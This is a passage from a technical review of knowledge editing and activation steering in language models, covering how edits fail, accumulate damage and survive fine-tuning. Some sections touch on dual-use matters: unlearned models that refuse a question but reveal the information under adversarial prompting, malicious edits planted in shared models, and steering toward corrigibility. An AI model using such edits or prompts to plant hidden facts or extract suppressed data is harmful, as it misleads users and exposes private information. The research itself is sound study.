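The last row doesn't support Liu and colleagues' description of this as a collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited model gave the new answer to most ordinary prompts and nearly always avoided it when the prompt was negated.

They also reversed the experiment by editing in the negated statement, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asking what her mother language is. In 76% to 86% of cases on Multi-CounterFact and 34% to 56% on Wiki-Counterfact, the Llama model gave the answer the edit had denied. The problem therefore appears on every dataset in this reversed experiment.

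Liu and colleagues suggest that editors find shortcuts. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to an image makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label without changing what a person sees. An editor's objective rewards the model for producing "English" but doesn't cover cases where it shouldn't. This explanation is plausible for ROME and related editors because the words "is" and "is not" come after the name, so they can't affect the key that these editors use. Whether the negation changes the model's answer depends on the layers that the edit didn't change.

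Other questions about the same subject show a similar pattern. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of the edited subject, which is like asking who designed the Space Needle after an edit that places it in Paris. The models preferred the edit's new answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. Unedited models did so in only 2% to 6% of cases, so the editing is clearly responsible here.

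Liu and colleagues' main results on negation don't include the unedited models, which may also handle "is not" badly. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of the failure comes from editing.

The second test asks the edited model to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. With Qwen, the nine editors had an efficacy of 65% to 94% on Multi-CounterFact, but the model judged only 27% to 37% of the statements correctly. On zsRE it scored 46% to 55%, about what guessing would give. But one editor, EMMET, rose from 38.2% to 74.1% on MQuAKE.

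Scores far below 50% mean that the model usually answered "false" to the edited statement. It may still retain the old fact, or it may tend to answer "false" to statements of this form. Also testing the old statement would distinguish these explanations, since if the edit had worked, the model should label the new statement true and the old one false.

### Do the consequences follow?

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that people in the surrounding city speak French. When the RippleEdits benchmark appeared in 2023, editing methods generally struggled to produce such ripple effects, and later benchmarks with multi-step questions gave similar results. Ye and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation.

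Let $p$ be a distribution that covers only the text of the edit request, "The Space Needle is located in Paris". An editor tries to make the model's distribution $P$ fit it, and a perfect fit means

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, P) = 0$$

This condition constrains the model only on texts that have positive probability under $p$. A question $z$ about the local language has $p(z)=0$, so a model that fits the request perfectly may still answer $z$ in any way. Its answer depends on its earlier training and on details of the editor, such as which layer it changes. Some methods add consequences of the edited fact to the request, but someone has to list them in advance, and any consequence missing from the list remains unconstrained.

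The argument rules out a guarantee based on the edit request alone, but ripple effects can still succeed in practice, and Ye and colleagues found that they often do in current models. Older tests present a multi-step question as a text to complete, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and check only the very next tokens for the answer. Ye and colleagues instead put such questions to edited models in a chat, with no limit on the length of the reply. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 5 for agreement with the edited fact, and the average was rescaled to a maximum of 100. The scoring model's ratings agreed closely with human ratings.

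Qwen3.5-9B, a recent 9-billion-parameter model, scored 65.8 after editing with ROME, compared with 6.4 unedited. The score is an average grade, not a success rate; 56.7% of the edited model's replies received full marks and 24.2% received zero. Stronger models did better with the same editor. With MEMIT, the score rose from 47 on a half-billion-parameter model to 60.8 on Qwen3.5-9B.

Chat may help because the model writes out the intermediate steps. In 81.3% of the correct replies that Ye and colleagues classified, the ROME-edited model worked through the steps in order, for example by first writing that the tower is in Paris and then using its ordinary knowledge that Parisians speak French. The edit has to work only for the first step, because once the new fact is in the text, the model can reason from it as it would from a fact in the prompt.

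The earlier failures were therefore partly due to how researchers asked. Edited models can reason with a new fact, but the strongest model that Ye and colleagues tested didn't use it in about one reply in four. These questions also cover only one kind of ripple effect, chains that start from the edited fact. They don't include reversed statements, which Meng and colleagues found to need a separate edit.

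### Is the old fact gone, or only outvoted?

The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can change the answer in two ways. It can remove whatever supports "Seattle", or leave that support in place and add stronger support for "Paris". Ordinary efficacy tests can't distinguish between these, but the difference shows when the prompt adds support for the old answer.

Gu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether an edited model chooses the new answer as well as writing it. After making 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave the model its old answer and the new one as options, with "uncertain" as a third in some tests, and told it to choose from its own memory. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it.

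| Editor | Generates the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit, both newer than AlphaEdit, barely changed the model's choices. Some of the same researchers had developed UltraEdit. When "uncertain" was one of the options, models edited with either method chose the new answer even less often than the unedited model did. AlphaEdit largely passed the test, so not every editor shows surface compliance, but it also disturbed unrelated knowledge the most of the three.

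AlphaEdit's edits usually failed when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the edited model then chose the new answer in only 5.9% of cases. Operators of retrieval systems want the model to follow the documents in its prompt, so some change is desirable. But the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited model, which did so in 14.0% of cases after reading the same kind of passage.

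Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times, first to the correct answer, then to a false one, and then back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the third. The rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit, and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit. Gu and colleagues attribute this to residues of the earlier versions. But the model had received 3,000 edits by the end of the third round, compared with 1,000 after the first, so general damage from editing could account for part of the decline. A comparison with 2,000 edits to unrelated facts between the first and last rounds would show how much.

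#### Attention heads that favour the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, examined what happens inside a model when an edit fails in this way. They call an edit superficial if it holds on the plain prompt but reverts when the surrounding text brings up the old answer. In one setting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edits made with AlphaEdit always held on plain prompts but reverted 72.5% of the time when such text was added. The test contained only facts for which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so 72.5% is not a failure rate for edits in general.

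Xie and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by copying activations from a run with the extra text into a run without it. The extra text mainly weakened the new answer in the early layers at the subject's last token, and did little to strengthen the old one there. The old answer overtook the new one in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt.

Xie and colleagues traced the second effect to attention. Each attention block has several heads, and each head selects positions in the text and copies information from them. To see which answer a head pushes the model towards, they applied the model's final output step directly to what the head adds to the residual stream. Only a few heads pushed strongly towards the old answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, these included one in layer 27 and two in the last layer.

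Switching off the heads that favoured the old answer in ROME-edited models lowered that answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer remained more likely than the new one in all six combinations of model and editor that Xie and colleagues tried, so these heads only partly explain why the old answer persists.

It is also unclear whether the heads contain the original knowledge, as Xie and colleagues conclude. The added text always mentioned the old answer, so the heads could have copied it from there. Adding a wrong answer that the model had never learned would help to decide between these explanations. If the same heads promoted that answer just as strongly, copying would be enough to explain the result.

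Machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a model, such as private details about a person, has the same problem. Xie and colleagues studied 50 cases in which an unlearned Llama model with 3 billion parameters declined an ordinary question but gave the information when prompted adversarially. Late attention heads again supported the suppressed answer. When the researchers removed the parts of those heads' output that supported it most, the answer's average probability fell from 54.0% to 29.0%. The experiment establishes that a refusal is poor evidence that the information is gone, but not how often the information comes back, because the researchers selected cases in which it did.

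#### One mask for many edits

Recovering old facts without any misleading text is stronger evidence that they remain. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train a mask, a fixed pattern that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero. They trained a separate mask for each combination of model and editor, aiming to make the old answers more likely than the new ones while changing the model's other behaviour little. They then applied the masks to edits from outside the training set.

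The masks zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries in the edited matrix. On the unseen edits, the old answer then ranked above the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method (ROME or MEMIT), compared with at most 7% before masking. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The unseen edits concerned the same ten relations as the training edits, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of fact.

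The old information is still in the matrix, as expected, because ROME adds a rank-one term to the original weights, and anyone who knows that term can subtract it. The new finding is that a single pattern works for edits it wasn't fitted to. Some shared structure follows from ROME's formula, in which every edit to a given model uses the same matrix $C^{-1}$, but Holmov and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. In their account, the edited MLP adds an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers responds to it so heavily that the old fact doesn't reach the output.

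In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was about 35 times its normal size. Later MLPs contributed about as much as they had for the original fact, while the contribution from attention rose sharply. The masks removed most of that rise. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edited layer changed only modestly, and the extra attention appeared many layers later.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that edits need the mechanism to succeed. But 38% of edits still succeeded, so ROME may sometimes work without the mechanism, or the mask may block it incompletely.

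Most ROME and MEMIT edits are better described as overriding the old fact than as erasing it. Holmov and colleagues think this also explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts, since the facts connected to the old answer stay as they were. Ye and colleagues' chat results limit that explanation, because a model that first writes down the new fact can often reason from it even though the old one is still recoverable. No one has yet run the mask test on AlphaEdit or hypernetwork-based editors.

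### How much have newer editors improved?

No editor does well on all these tests, and newer editors don't consistently beat older ones. AlphaEdit has the best result in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. But in one of Xie and colleagues' settings, it reverted 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the older MEMIT. On negated Multi-CounterFact prompts with Llama, AlphaEdit gave the wrong answer in 73.1% of cases and MEMIT in 69.4%.

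MEMIT-LTI adds constraints to MEMIT that are meant to stop the model from tying the new answer too closely to the subject's name. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama, it slightly lowered the rate of wrong answers on negated prompts, from 69.4% to 66.9% on Multi-CounterFact and from 87.0% to 83.0% on zsRE, and efficacy fell by at most two points. With Qwen, the rate on Multi-CounterFact fell much further, from 72.2% to 52.2%, but efficacy fell from 93.4% to 65.0%, so much of that improvement may come from edits that didn't take hold.

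Ye and colleagues obtained a better result with a much simpler change, lowering the learning rate in MEMIT's search for the new value vector from the usual 0.5 to 0.01. At the usual rate, MEMIT takes large steps and then shrinks the vector if it has grown too long, but the resulting vectors are still far longer than those the model normally produces. The lower rate gave vectors of normal length, and this version of MEMIT did better than MEMIT-LTI on every measure of edit success and overfitting that they compared on Llama-3.1-8B.

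The finding fits Holmov and colleagues' account, in which edits work through an abnormally strong signal. If the account is right, gentler edits should depend less on extra attention, and a mask trained on ordinary edits should reverse fewer of the gentler ones. Testing this would show whether gentler editing makes edits more durable or only improves their scores.

### What each test would entitle an operator to claim

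Passing a test supports a claim about what that test measures. The claim is either statistical or limited to the tested cases, depending on how the operator chose the prompts.

| Test | What passing supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy with teacher forcing | The new answer is likely once the model has part of it | The model may never begin that answer |
| Whole answers in the format of real use | Users who ask in this way get the new answer | Other formats and contexts |
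| Negated and true/false questions | The model does more than link a name to a word, for the forms tested | Other forms of question that need the same fact |
| Multi-step questions in chat | The model can reason from the new fact in chains of this kind | Consequences that nobody wrote a test for |
| Old answer among the options or in the prompt | The new answer withstands this kind of competition | Stronger or different contrary text |
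| Attempts to recover the old fact from the model | These particular methods did not recover it | Another method may |

Which of these claims an operator needs depends on the reason for the edit. An operator correcting a museum's opening hours mainly needs whole answers to be correct in the format visitors use, and it does little harm if the old hours remain recoverable. If the edit is meant to remove a person's home address, the old information needs to be gone, and high efficacy is almost irrelevant. Only attempts to recover the address test this directly, and even if they fail, a method nobody has tried might succeed.

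## What else changes in an edited model, and do edits survive later changes?

An operator who uses editing to keep a model up to date will make hundreds or thousands of changes, and may then fine-tune, merge or compress the model. Most editors severely damage a model within 1,000 sequential edits, which are edits applied one after another to the same model.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time and then let the model write whole answers. The table gives ranges across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

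| Editor | Edited questions answered correctly | Unrelated questions answered as before |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 23–53% | 0.4–20% |
| WISE | 6–20% | 0.3–18% |
| GRACE | 1.5–2.2% | 100% |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | 0–0.2% | 0–3% |

The average success rate was 9.3%, or about 3% excluding fine-tuning. GRACE stores its edits in a separate memory, which protects unrelated answers, but it hardly ever produced the new answers. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in one batch, but no batch size brought MEMIT or fine-tuning to 30% success after 1,000 edits.

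Real corrections arrive in much larger numbers. *WikiBigEdit*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, is a benchmark of over 500,000 question-answer pairs built from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Many editing methods scaled poorly on it, and simpler alternatives such as retrieval or continued fine-tuning sometimes worked better.

### Why damage accumulates

ROME's formula shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one, and these shifts add up across edits. Suppose an unrelated key has an overlap of 0.01 with each of 1,000 edited keys, and every edit changes its own value by the same amount. Their combined effect on the unrelated key is about a third of a full edit if the changes point in unrelated directions ($0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$), and ten times a full edit if they all point the same way.

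Later edits shift the outputs for earlier edited keys too. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches were also less successful. The formula can't repair this damage because it keeps outputs close to those of the current matrix, including errors from earlier edits.

Some editors also rely on measurements of the original model. MEMIT uses key statistics collected before any editing, but an edit to layer 3 of GPT-J changes the keys that reach layers 4 to 8. MEND's dependence on the original weights causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning held up better because it works from the current model at each step. But outdated key statistics can't explain ROME's failure. ROME edits a single layer, so the layers below it stay the same and a given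 text still produces the same keys at the edited layer.

A better explanation for ROME is that the edited weights grow. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues simplify the update by setting $C$ to the identity matrix. Let $\|W\|^2$ be the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Expanding it for the edited matrix $\hat W$ shows how much one edit adds:

$$\|\hat W\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|Wk_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

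The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both vectors had length 1 and $\|W\|^2$ stayed at 2. With $v_* = (0,3)$, it would have risen to 10.

A larger matrix returns longer vectors, and the search for a new value starts from the vector the matrix currently returns. Later edits therefore tend to write longer values, which enlarge the matrix further. Liu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both old and new values rise roughly linearly with $\|W\|^2$, with a steeper slope for the new ones. If the slopes are $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$, and $c$ is the typical value of $1/\|k\|^2$, each edit multiplies $\|W\|^2$ by about $1 + c\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$, apart from a constant term.

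If each edit increased $\|W\|^2$ by 0.1%, it would grow exponentially, reaching 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times after 10,000. A model could therefore appear to work normally through many edits and then fail abruptly. The equation for a single edit is exact, but the exponential growth depends on the measured slopes. The measured growth in Llama 3 and GPT-J under MEMIT was close to exponential.

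### General ability and safety

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how editing affects a model's other abilities, tested several models on knowledge, arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension after sequential edits. Most editing methods left Llama 2's scores roughly unchanged after fewer than 20 edits. KN did serious damage in fewer than ten, while PMET, which resembles MEMIT, did little damage after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

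Newer editors can do much less damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited an 8-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning and then tested it on mathematical problems. With ROME, average accuracy fell by 2.7 points after ten edits and was close to zero after 100. With MEND, it was zero after ten. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss after 100 edits, and some scores rose slightly. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the damage is largely independent of the editing algorithm.

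Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, even if its developers trained it to be safe. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model classifies statements as toxic or harmless. A model that had lost some of its ability to process language would do worse on both for that reason alone. Neither test includes requests for help with anything harmful, so the results don't show whether an edited model still refuses them.

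### The collapse hypothesis

Ren and colleagues offer a general reason why small changes to weights might ruin a whole model. Suppose one records a layer's activations on many texts and finds the principal directions, along which they vary most, next most and so on. The dimensional collapse hypothesis, also called the representation space collapse hypothesis, says that this variation is very uneven, so that the model has some directions with extremely weak signals. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative distortion is

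$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal along that direction. A shift of 0.01 is a 1% disturbance where the signal is usually about 1, but ten times the signal where it is usually about 0.001.

By this definition, equal shifts cause larger relative distortions in weaker directions. Ren and colleagues extend this result to sequential editing by assuming that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation and that the principal directions stay roughly fixed. If the edits also all push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. In their own measurements, however, the weaker directions soon drift, so the assumption of fixed directions fails where the predicted relative distortion is largest. They argue that this drift makes the real damage worse than predicted.

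They describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and don't derive the step from distorted activations to wrong answers. Their evidence is the correlation between distortion and performance as edits accumulate. The correlation with efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but a statistically insignificant −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, since distortion and failure would both increase with the number of edits even if neither caused the other.

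Their measurements after a single edit are a bigger problem. At layer 5 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, $R_k$ averaged 339 and exceeded 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions. These figures were the same for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, yet one edit with any of them leaves the model working, so a large $R_k$ is not enough to ruin a model. The three editors differ greatly over long sequences of edits, and their identical figures after one edit may even mean that the measurement picks up something other than the edit.

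Other researchers locate the damage elsewhere. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) links a model's general abilities to the dominant directions of its weight matrices and finds that these directions are highly sensitive to editing. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model* (2025) finds, across six editors, that failures coincide with the weight vectors becoming less evenly spread over different directions, a loss of "hyperspherical uniformity". *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues) reports that an edit also distorts the model's representations of entities other than its target, which harms recall and reasoning.

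These accounts may describe parts of the same process, but they suggest different remedies. Researchers could compare them by protecting the weak activation directions in one experiment and the dominant weight directions in another. The protection that kept the model working longer would point to the more likely cause.

### Correcting the model with text

Ren and colleagues also compared editors with selective contextual reasoning, which does not change the model's weights. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the same group, explains that this method stores corrections as text. For each question, the system searches the stored corrections and adds any relevant ones to the prompt. If it finds none, the model receives only the question.

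The table gives scores for the reasoning model after sequential zsRE edits. The model wrote whole answers, and another model judged them.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Questions outside the edit scope | Further reasoning with the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Stored text | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

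The unedited model scores only 15.5 on outside questions, so the stored text caused no measurable loss there. AlphaEdit roughly halved the score. On the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 for efficacy but only 8.6 for further reasoning.

The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because the store contained the facts needed to answer the questions. Finding the right entry would be harder in a large collection of documents that partly contradict one another. Retrieval also slows every answer, which editing weights does not. But the gap is wide enough that an operator would need a specific reason to prefer edited weights, such as having to run the model without a document store.

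Ren and colleagues also found that, even when an edit produced the right next token, the reasoning model often returned to the outdated fact when it reasoned at greater length. In Ye and colleagues' chat tests, by contrast, writing out the steps helped edited models use the new fact. These results are compatible, since a chain of reasoning that starts by stating the new fact supports it, while one that starts by recalling related facts may bring back the old answer.

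### Attempts at repair

To limit weight growth, Liu and colleagues rescale each new value vector to a fixed length before writing it into the matrix. They choose this length using trial edits on the original model. New values then can't lengthen as the matrix grows, and each edit multiplies $\|W\|^2$ by about $1 - c\,s_{\text{old}}$ and adds a constant. If this factor lies between 0 and 1, as their measurements indicate, the norm stays bounded however many edits follow.

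Tests of the method used the full zsRE and CounterFact datasets, with 19,086 and 20,877 edits made one at a time. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 89.8% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 49.1% | 1.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 50.0% | 22.3% |
| UltraEdit | 60.1% | 43.9% | 77.6% |
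| RLEdit | 65.4% | 47.9% | 81.6% |
| Rescaled values | 98.0% | 60.4% | 93.2% |

CounterFact compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50% on both measures, as MEMIT's did. The rescaled editor's specificity of 60.4% is therefore much closer to that of such a model than to the original 89.8%. On zsRE, where the outside questions concern randomly chosen facts, specificity barely changed (32.1% before editing, 32.2% after). The method prevents collapse and keeps edits effective, but the model still loses some knowledge of neighbouring facts.

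Rescaling also works less evenly on other models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, specificity on CounterFact fell only to 73.2%, but paraphrase success was 55.1%, below AlphaEdit's 58.4%.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different safeguard, lifelong normalisation, which UltraEdit and RLEdit already use. For each edit, these editors compute the gradient at the edited matrix's output, which indicates how the output should change. Lifelong normalisation subtracts the running average of these gradients and divides by their running standard deviation. It normalises the matrix's inputs in the same way. Unlike MEMIT's fixed statistics, these are updated as editing proceeds, so they reflect the changing model.

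Ma and colleagues tested UltraEdit and RLEdit on 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in 200 batches. Without the normalisation, performance collapsed. With it, edits in the second half of the sequence worked better when the first half had already been made than when editing began at the midpoint. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that earlier edits provide more data for estimating the distribution of the gradients. Their own editor, StableEdit, begins with warm-up edits for the same reason, and also corrects for correlations between the gradient's entries.

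Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the estimated average gradient shrinks towards zero, and successive updates become nearly perpendicular to each other and stay bounded in size. One condition is that edits come independently from a single distribution, but real corrections often arrive in clusters, such as when an election brings in hundreds of new officeholders. The proof also assumes that the gradient statistics change less and less as editing continues, which the researchers can check only indirectly. Small updates keep those statistics steady, so the proof is better as an explanation of how stable editing can sustain itself than as evidence that a given model will become stable.

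How many edits a method can make before it fails also depends on the test. In Liu and colleagues' runs of about 20,000 single edits, UltraEdit and RLEdit did well on zsRE but had CounterFact specificity below 50%. Both also did poorly on Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test after only 1,000 edits.

### More training on the same changes

The number of examples used for each change matters too. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit, an editing method, with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using between 1 and 10,000 training samples for each method. Many of these samples are reworded questions about connected facts, so 10,000 samples doesn't mean 10,000 separate edits. The facts form hierarchies, with broad concepts at the top and specific details, such as the year of a discovery, at the bottom.

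Editing often changed connected facts that it should have left alone, especially when the target was a broad concept, whereas unlearning usually failed to spread beyond its target. As the number of samples grew, some models reached what Luo and colleagues call consistency collapse, in which the updated fact contradicts the model's other outputs. Editing enforced the new fact more strongly and needed less data, but unlearning did less harm to performance on other subjects and on adversarial questions. The study tested only one method of each kind, so it doesn't show that these differences hold for editing and unlearning in general. Its unlearning method also trains the model on a replacement fact, so it isn't pure removal.

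### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular task after acquiring it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, 2025) tested how fine-tuning affects edits across 254 combinations of model, editor, dataset and training method. The table shows the efficacy of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

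| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How well edits survive fine-tuning depends so heavily on the model and training method that no single rate would be useful. Full fine-tuning hardly affected edits in GPT-J but removed most of them from Llama 2. In a few cases efficacy rose, perhaps because training removed edits that had interfered with one another. Larger sets of edits were often more fragile. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reduced efficacy from 89.8% to 50.0%.

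When an edit disappears, the old fact doesn't always return. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning, the model answered "London". An operator who monitors only for the old answer would miss this failure.

Fine-tuning can undo edits even when the training data doesn't mention the edited facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) removed all examples related to the edits and still found the edits vulnerable, though how vulnerable depended on the task and the editing method. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations much more than editing did, and in a largely unrelated direction.

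They suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite AlphaEdit's edits especially easily because the edits lie in directions that ordinary text doesn't use. But ordinary gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys that the training text produces, so it would leave unused directions unchanged. Changes in other layers may be the more likely cause, since they can alter the key that the model computes for the edited subject.

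Fine-tuning might also remove malicious edits from a model obtained from someone else. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the edited layers, or only the others, removes more edits than training all layers, but the comparison looks unreliable. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to CounterFact facts, they give an efficacy of 90.6% after training all layers, against 57.8% and 60.3% for the restricted versions. However, their main results list the 90.6% under GPT-2 XL, and give 52.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 after LoRA and a similar method. With those figures, restricting the training offers no advantage. In any case, roughly half the edits survived, which is far too many for anyone relying on fine-tuning to clean a model.

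### Merging and quantisation

Merging combines the weights of several models, or several sets of changes, into one model. *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) adds a merging step after inserting facts by fine-tuning. After merging, editing accuracy fell by around 5%, and the model regained part of its general ability. On C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, the merged model scored 68.4%, still below the original model's 79.6%.

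Merging edits from different organisations is harder, and a guarantee that holds for each set of edits may not hold for the combination. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) considers parties such as hospitals that each edit a shared model without revealing their edit requests. Merging their AlphaEdit updates reduced edit success by 17.4 points and accuracy on neighbouring facts by 4.2 points. Each update satisfied AlphaEdit's null-space constraint almost perfectly on its own, but up to 14% of the merged update fell outside the null space. A plain sum of updates that leave the same keys unchanged would also leave them unchanged, but the merging rule weighted each update by a covariance matrix, which can break this property.

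Quantisation represents a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less computing power to run. No figure seems to be available for how many edited facts survive it, but there is evidence about facts learned in original training. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), rounding activations to four bits made each model fail 139 to 164 questions it had previously answered correctly, and answer correctly only 44 to 58 that it had previously failed. Facts that few other models had learned disappeared first. Edited facts could be more fragile for the same reason, or less fragile if Holmov and colleagues are right that edits work through an unusually strong signal.

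## How does steering work?

To steer a model, the software that runs it either adds a vector to the residual stream or removes the part of the stream along a chosen direction. Both operations assume that the behaviour being steered corresponds to a direction in activation space. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't build up damage the way sequential editing does.

### The linear representation hypothesis

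This assumption goes back to older language models that gave each word a single vector. In some of them, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" was about the same as that between "woman" and "man", so adding one fixed gender vector to "king" gave roughly the vector for "queen". The pattern was less general than it first seemed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

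The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction leads from each day to the next. The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and inputs that each such claim concerns.

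How researchers define the feature can determine the result. In one experiment, researchers tried to read the board from the activations of a model trained on the game Othello, using a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries). The probe distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy.

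Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three meanings of "linear": that a concept corresponds to a single direction, that a linear probe can measure it, and that adding a vector changes it without changing other concepts. Steering needs the last of these properties, which Park and colleagues prove for the model's final layer. There, the model compares its final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and the word's probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))$. Adding $c\,v$ to $\lambda$ therefore changes the log odds between two words by

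$$\Delta\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = c\,v\cdot\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big)$$

Suppose $v$ has a positive inner product with $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and is perpendicular to $\gamma(\text{roi})-\gamma(\text{king})$, where "roi" is French for "king". Adding $v$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged.

That would be steering without side effects, but the proof covers only the step from the final activation to the next word. As Lee and colleagues point out, it doesn't extend to the middle layers, where experiments usually find that steering works best.

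### Contrastive activation addition

The standard way to obtain a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions. One tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. They make two copies of the question, one ending with the letter A and the other with B. The copy that ends in A shows corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify the model.

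They then run the model on both copies and record the activation at the answer letter in layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference over a dataset $D$ of such pairs:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big(a_\ell(p,c_+)-a_\ell(p,c_-)\big)$$

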